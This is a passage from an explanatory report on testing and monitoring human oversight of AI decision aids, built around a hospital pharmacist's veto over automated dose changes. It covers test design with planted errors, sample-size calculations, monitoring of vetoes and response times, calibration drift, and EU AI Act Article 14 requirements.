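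Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, measured the first three in the same 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who draw up shift plans. The participants used a prototype that forecast how much care a ward's patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Each participant saw the forecasts as plain lines and as lines inside a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. A third version, always shown last, also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

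The chart-reading scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means naming all the right days and no others.

| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days when the forecast of care was most certain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding days when the forecast of absences was least certain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

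Adding the band lowered people's confidence by about a point. They could still find the days that needed action, but most could not read the uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained it. Questionnaires about trust and user experience showed no significant difference between the versions, so a hospital that relied on the questionnaires would have missed the problem.

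Confidence had no significant link to scores on the chart-reading questions that all three versions shared, but with 16 people, the study could easily have missed one. The drop in confidence may not be a fault, because the plain line did not show how uncertain the forecasts were.

In a second task, participants accepted or declined six changes that the software suggested to a shift plan. Most of their comments on the software's explanations were positive, but they accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions whether or not they saw explanations. With explanations, they spent 65% of their time looking at the shift plan itself, compared with 73% without them. Rollwagen and colleagues did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether participants declined the right ones.

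### Building the test

A test of the pharmacist's screen could run as follows.

1. Recruit the pharmacists who will use the screen, including night and temporary staff.
2. Reproduce their working conditions. Each change has a thirty-second window and goes ahead if nobody answers. Announcements arrive in the same bunches as on the ward, and the pharmacists have their usual other work to do.
3. Collect past dose changes that senior clinicians have judged to be right, and plant errors in some of them, such as another patient's weight or an outdated kidney result. Show a known confidence with every change.
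4. Have each pharmacist work some sessions with the risk display and some with a screen that announces only the change. Use different cases in each session and vary the order, so that practice does not favour one screen.
5. Work out what would have happened on the same cases if the software had acted alone.
6. For each screen, report the catch rate, the false veto rate, d′, c and the time taken. Count every change that ran out of time as let through, and report how many there were.

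The hospital should decide what result it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to call a display a success based on whichever measure happened to improve.

### How many errors the test needs

The number of errors determines how precisely the test can measure the catch rate. If the true rate is C and the hospital wants a 95% range of plus or minus e, it needs about

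$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,C(1-C)}{e^2}$$

errors. For a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 81. If 1% of the software's changes are wrong, the pharmacists would have to judge some 8,100 changes to meet 81 errors. At 16 seconds each, that is 36 hours of uninterrupted decisions, so the hospital has to plant errors.

The planted errors have to occur at the rates the confidence labels imply. If half of the changes marked "95% confident" were wrong, the pharmacists would soon learn to distrust the display, and the test would measure how they respond to a badly calibrated one. The following mix has 81 errors and keeps every label accurate.

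| Stated confidence | Changes | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | 140 | 14 |
| 95% | 140 | 7 |
| Total | 480 | 81 |

At one change a minute, this takes eight hours of working time, and several pharmacists can share the work. The 399 correct changes are enough to measure a false veto rate near 10% to within about 3 percentage points.

High-confidence errors are the hardest to test because they are rare. If the pharmacists caught 5 of the 7 errors marked 95%, the true catch rate for such errors could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%. The display also does the least to reveal these errors. If the display is calibrated, a test would need an average of 100 changes marked 99% to include one error.

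The figure of 81 also holds only if each error is an independent trial. If nine pharmacists see nine errors each, a careless one will probably miss several. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8, to about 146. If all nine see the same nine errors, the result depends more on those particular errors than on the display.

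Comparing two screens requires even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the hospital needs about 290 independent errors with each screen. It may need somewhat fewer if the same pharmacists use both. A small trial that finds no difference between a number and a bar is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

### The software acting alone

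The comparison with the software alone matters because people who oversee a good aid often do worse than the aid would without them. The comparison also has to use the real error rate on the ward rather than the rate in the test.

Suppose the pharmacists catch 80% of wrong changes and stop 10% of right ones, with the harms assumed earlier (19 for a wrong dose that goes ahead, 1 for a needless stop). If 5% of 1,000 changes are wrong, the total harm is 950 without the veto and 285 with it. If only 0.5% are wrong, the veto raises the total harm from 95 to about 119, because the pharmacists block about 100 good changes to stop 4 bad ones. At these rates, the veto does more harm than good when fewer than about 0.65% of changes are wrong, even without counting the pharmacists' time.

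A tougher test compares the pharmacists' decisions with a rule that automatically holds every change above a chosen risk. If the pharmacists do no better than the rule, their judgment adds nothing to the risk shown on the screen.

### What an unnatural error rate does to people

In the mix above, 17% of changes are wrong, compared with perhaps 1% on the ward. Pharmacists who see an error every few minutes will expect more errors and will probably be more willing to veto.

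Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the effect could be. At the test's error rate, a pharmacist with a d′ of 2.12 who always sets her readiness to veto at the level that minimizes expected loss would catch 96% of wrong changes and stop 34% of right ones. At an error rate of 1%, with the same d′, she would catch 61% and stop 3%. Real people adjust less precisely, but a catch rate measured in a test with many errors probably overstates the catch rate on the ward. Her d′ should change less between the test and the ward, provided that she keeps checking the changes.

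The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that vigilance declines over time when errors are rare. This would lower d′, which measures how well an operator distinguishes wrong AI decisions from correct ones, and a single day of testing with frequent errors would not reveal the decline.

Airports use a partial remedy called Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals during normal work and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. A hospital could similarly plant wrong dose changes among real ones, as long as a separate safeguard keeps any planted change the pharmacist misses from reaching the pump.

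Planting more errors gives the hospital a result sooner but raises the error rate further above its normal level. On a ward with 1,000 changes a month and 10 real errors, planting 10 more would double the error rate to about 2%, and the hospital would need eight months to collect its 81 planted errors. Ten such wards together would take less than a month. Pharmacists who know about the planted errors will probably look harder, but the measurement is still valid if the planting never stops, because they will always work under those conditions. A harder problem is that somebody has to think of the planted errors, and real ones may be less obvious.

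The concentrated test can compare displays in a few days, but planting errors occasionally gives a more believable catch rate.

### Monitoring vetoes by stated confidence

Once the screen is in use, the hospital can plot how often pharmacists veto changes at each level of stated confidence. If they veto changes marked 99% as often as changes marked 80%, they are ignoring the display or can't read it. If vetoes rise steadily as stated confidence falls, they are using the display, but they may not be looking at anything else, and the plot cannot show whether their vetoes were right.

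An overall rate of agreement is even less informative. The *TechDispatch* cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed 95% of the system's recommendations. Like the approval rates for Claude Code, that figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked.

### Monitoring response times

Reading a twenty-word announcement takes about five seconds at a typical speed, so a pharmacist who presses "no objection" one second after it appears has not read it. The hospital can set a cut-off for responses that are too fast, using the shortest time in which anyone reliably caught a planted error during the test. A rising share of responses below that cut-off is an early sign that people have stopped checking.

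A long response time doesn't prove that the operator reviewed a change carefully, because she may have been on the phone. Some very short times are harmless, for example when she has already discussed the change with a doctor. Without a "no objection" button, the hospital would have times only for the changes she stopped, and would need other records for the rest, such as whether she opened the chart.

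### Monitoring drift in calibration

New patients, new drugs or a software update can make stated confidence less accurate. The hospital compares confidence with outcomes each month to detect this, but vetoes distort the comparison.

In the earlier example, the pharmacist stopped 40 of 50 wrong changes and 95 of 950 right ones in a month. If every change had carried an accurate label of 95%, only 10 of the 865 changes that went ahead (1.2%) would still have been wrong. A hospital that looked only at those 865 would conclude that the software was 98.8% reliable and that its labels were too low. If it then raised the labels to 99%, the pharmacist would let through changes she used to check, and more patients would get wrong doses.

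The hospital can fix this by having clinicians judge a random sample of all announced changes, including those the pharmacist stopped, without knowing what she did. Even they will sometimes be unsure of the right dose. They would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% within about 100 reviewed changes, but would need about 1,000 to notice a fall from 99% to 98%. The *TechDispatch* suggests sampling more heavily where confidence is low or the risk is high. That is sensible for finding errors, but the hospital then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates calibration. Sampling also finds mistakes only after patients have received the dose.

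### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

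A veto button satisfies only part of this, because it blocks a single dose change. The pharmacist also needs a way to stop the software altogether, and somebody has to decide what counts as a safe state for a patient whose old dose is dangerous. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, a veto is generally not enough because the law requires approval. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work.

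These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council postponed Article 14 in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the later date probably applies to the infusion software. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

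One stated reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Standards are needed here because Article 14 calls for understanding, awareness and correct interpretation without saying how to measure them. It sets no catch rate or minimum time for a person to react. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias.

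In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether there is a stop button and whether staff are trained, or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how often they notice and correctly override bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but a hospital could tick every item while its pharmacists missed most errors. Observing overseers takes money and expertise, the results may not apply to another ward, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

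Some guidance is starting to cover testing. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, uses an insulin pump as one of its examples and recommends a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust the system too much. A draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on the time people need to react and on testing for automation bias. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

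### Aviation and nuclear standards

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) requires automated systems to be tested with representative users in a realistic setting before they go into service. The tests must include failures of the automation as well as normal operation. Their stated purpose is to ensure that the automation does not worsen operators' performance or increase their workload, which is less demanding than showing that operators catch its mistakes.

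The same standard says displays should be "intuitive, easy to understand, and easy to use", but gives no way to measure this. It also recommends spatial displays over text when workload is high, citing a source from 1981. The 2016 wildfire experiments support this recommendation, but later evidence on formats is too mixed for a general rule.

Some of the FAA's rules come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines on operator interfaces, including one that users must be able to see clearly how a display relates to their task. That rule also leaves "clearly" undefined. In a research report for the Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) examined automation that takes on more or less of the work as conditions change. They found little guidance for designers and reviewers of such systems. Their report includes a framework of performance measures for how people and automation work together,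 but it does not bind plant operators.

Until a standard supplies figures, the hospital can set its own. For "correctly interpret", it could require nine in ten pharmacists to pick out the riskiest of three changes from the screen within a few seconds. For "effectively overseen", it could require a measured catch rate whose 95% range stays above 60%, and less expected harm than the software would cause alone at the ward's real error rate.
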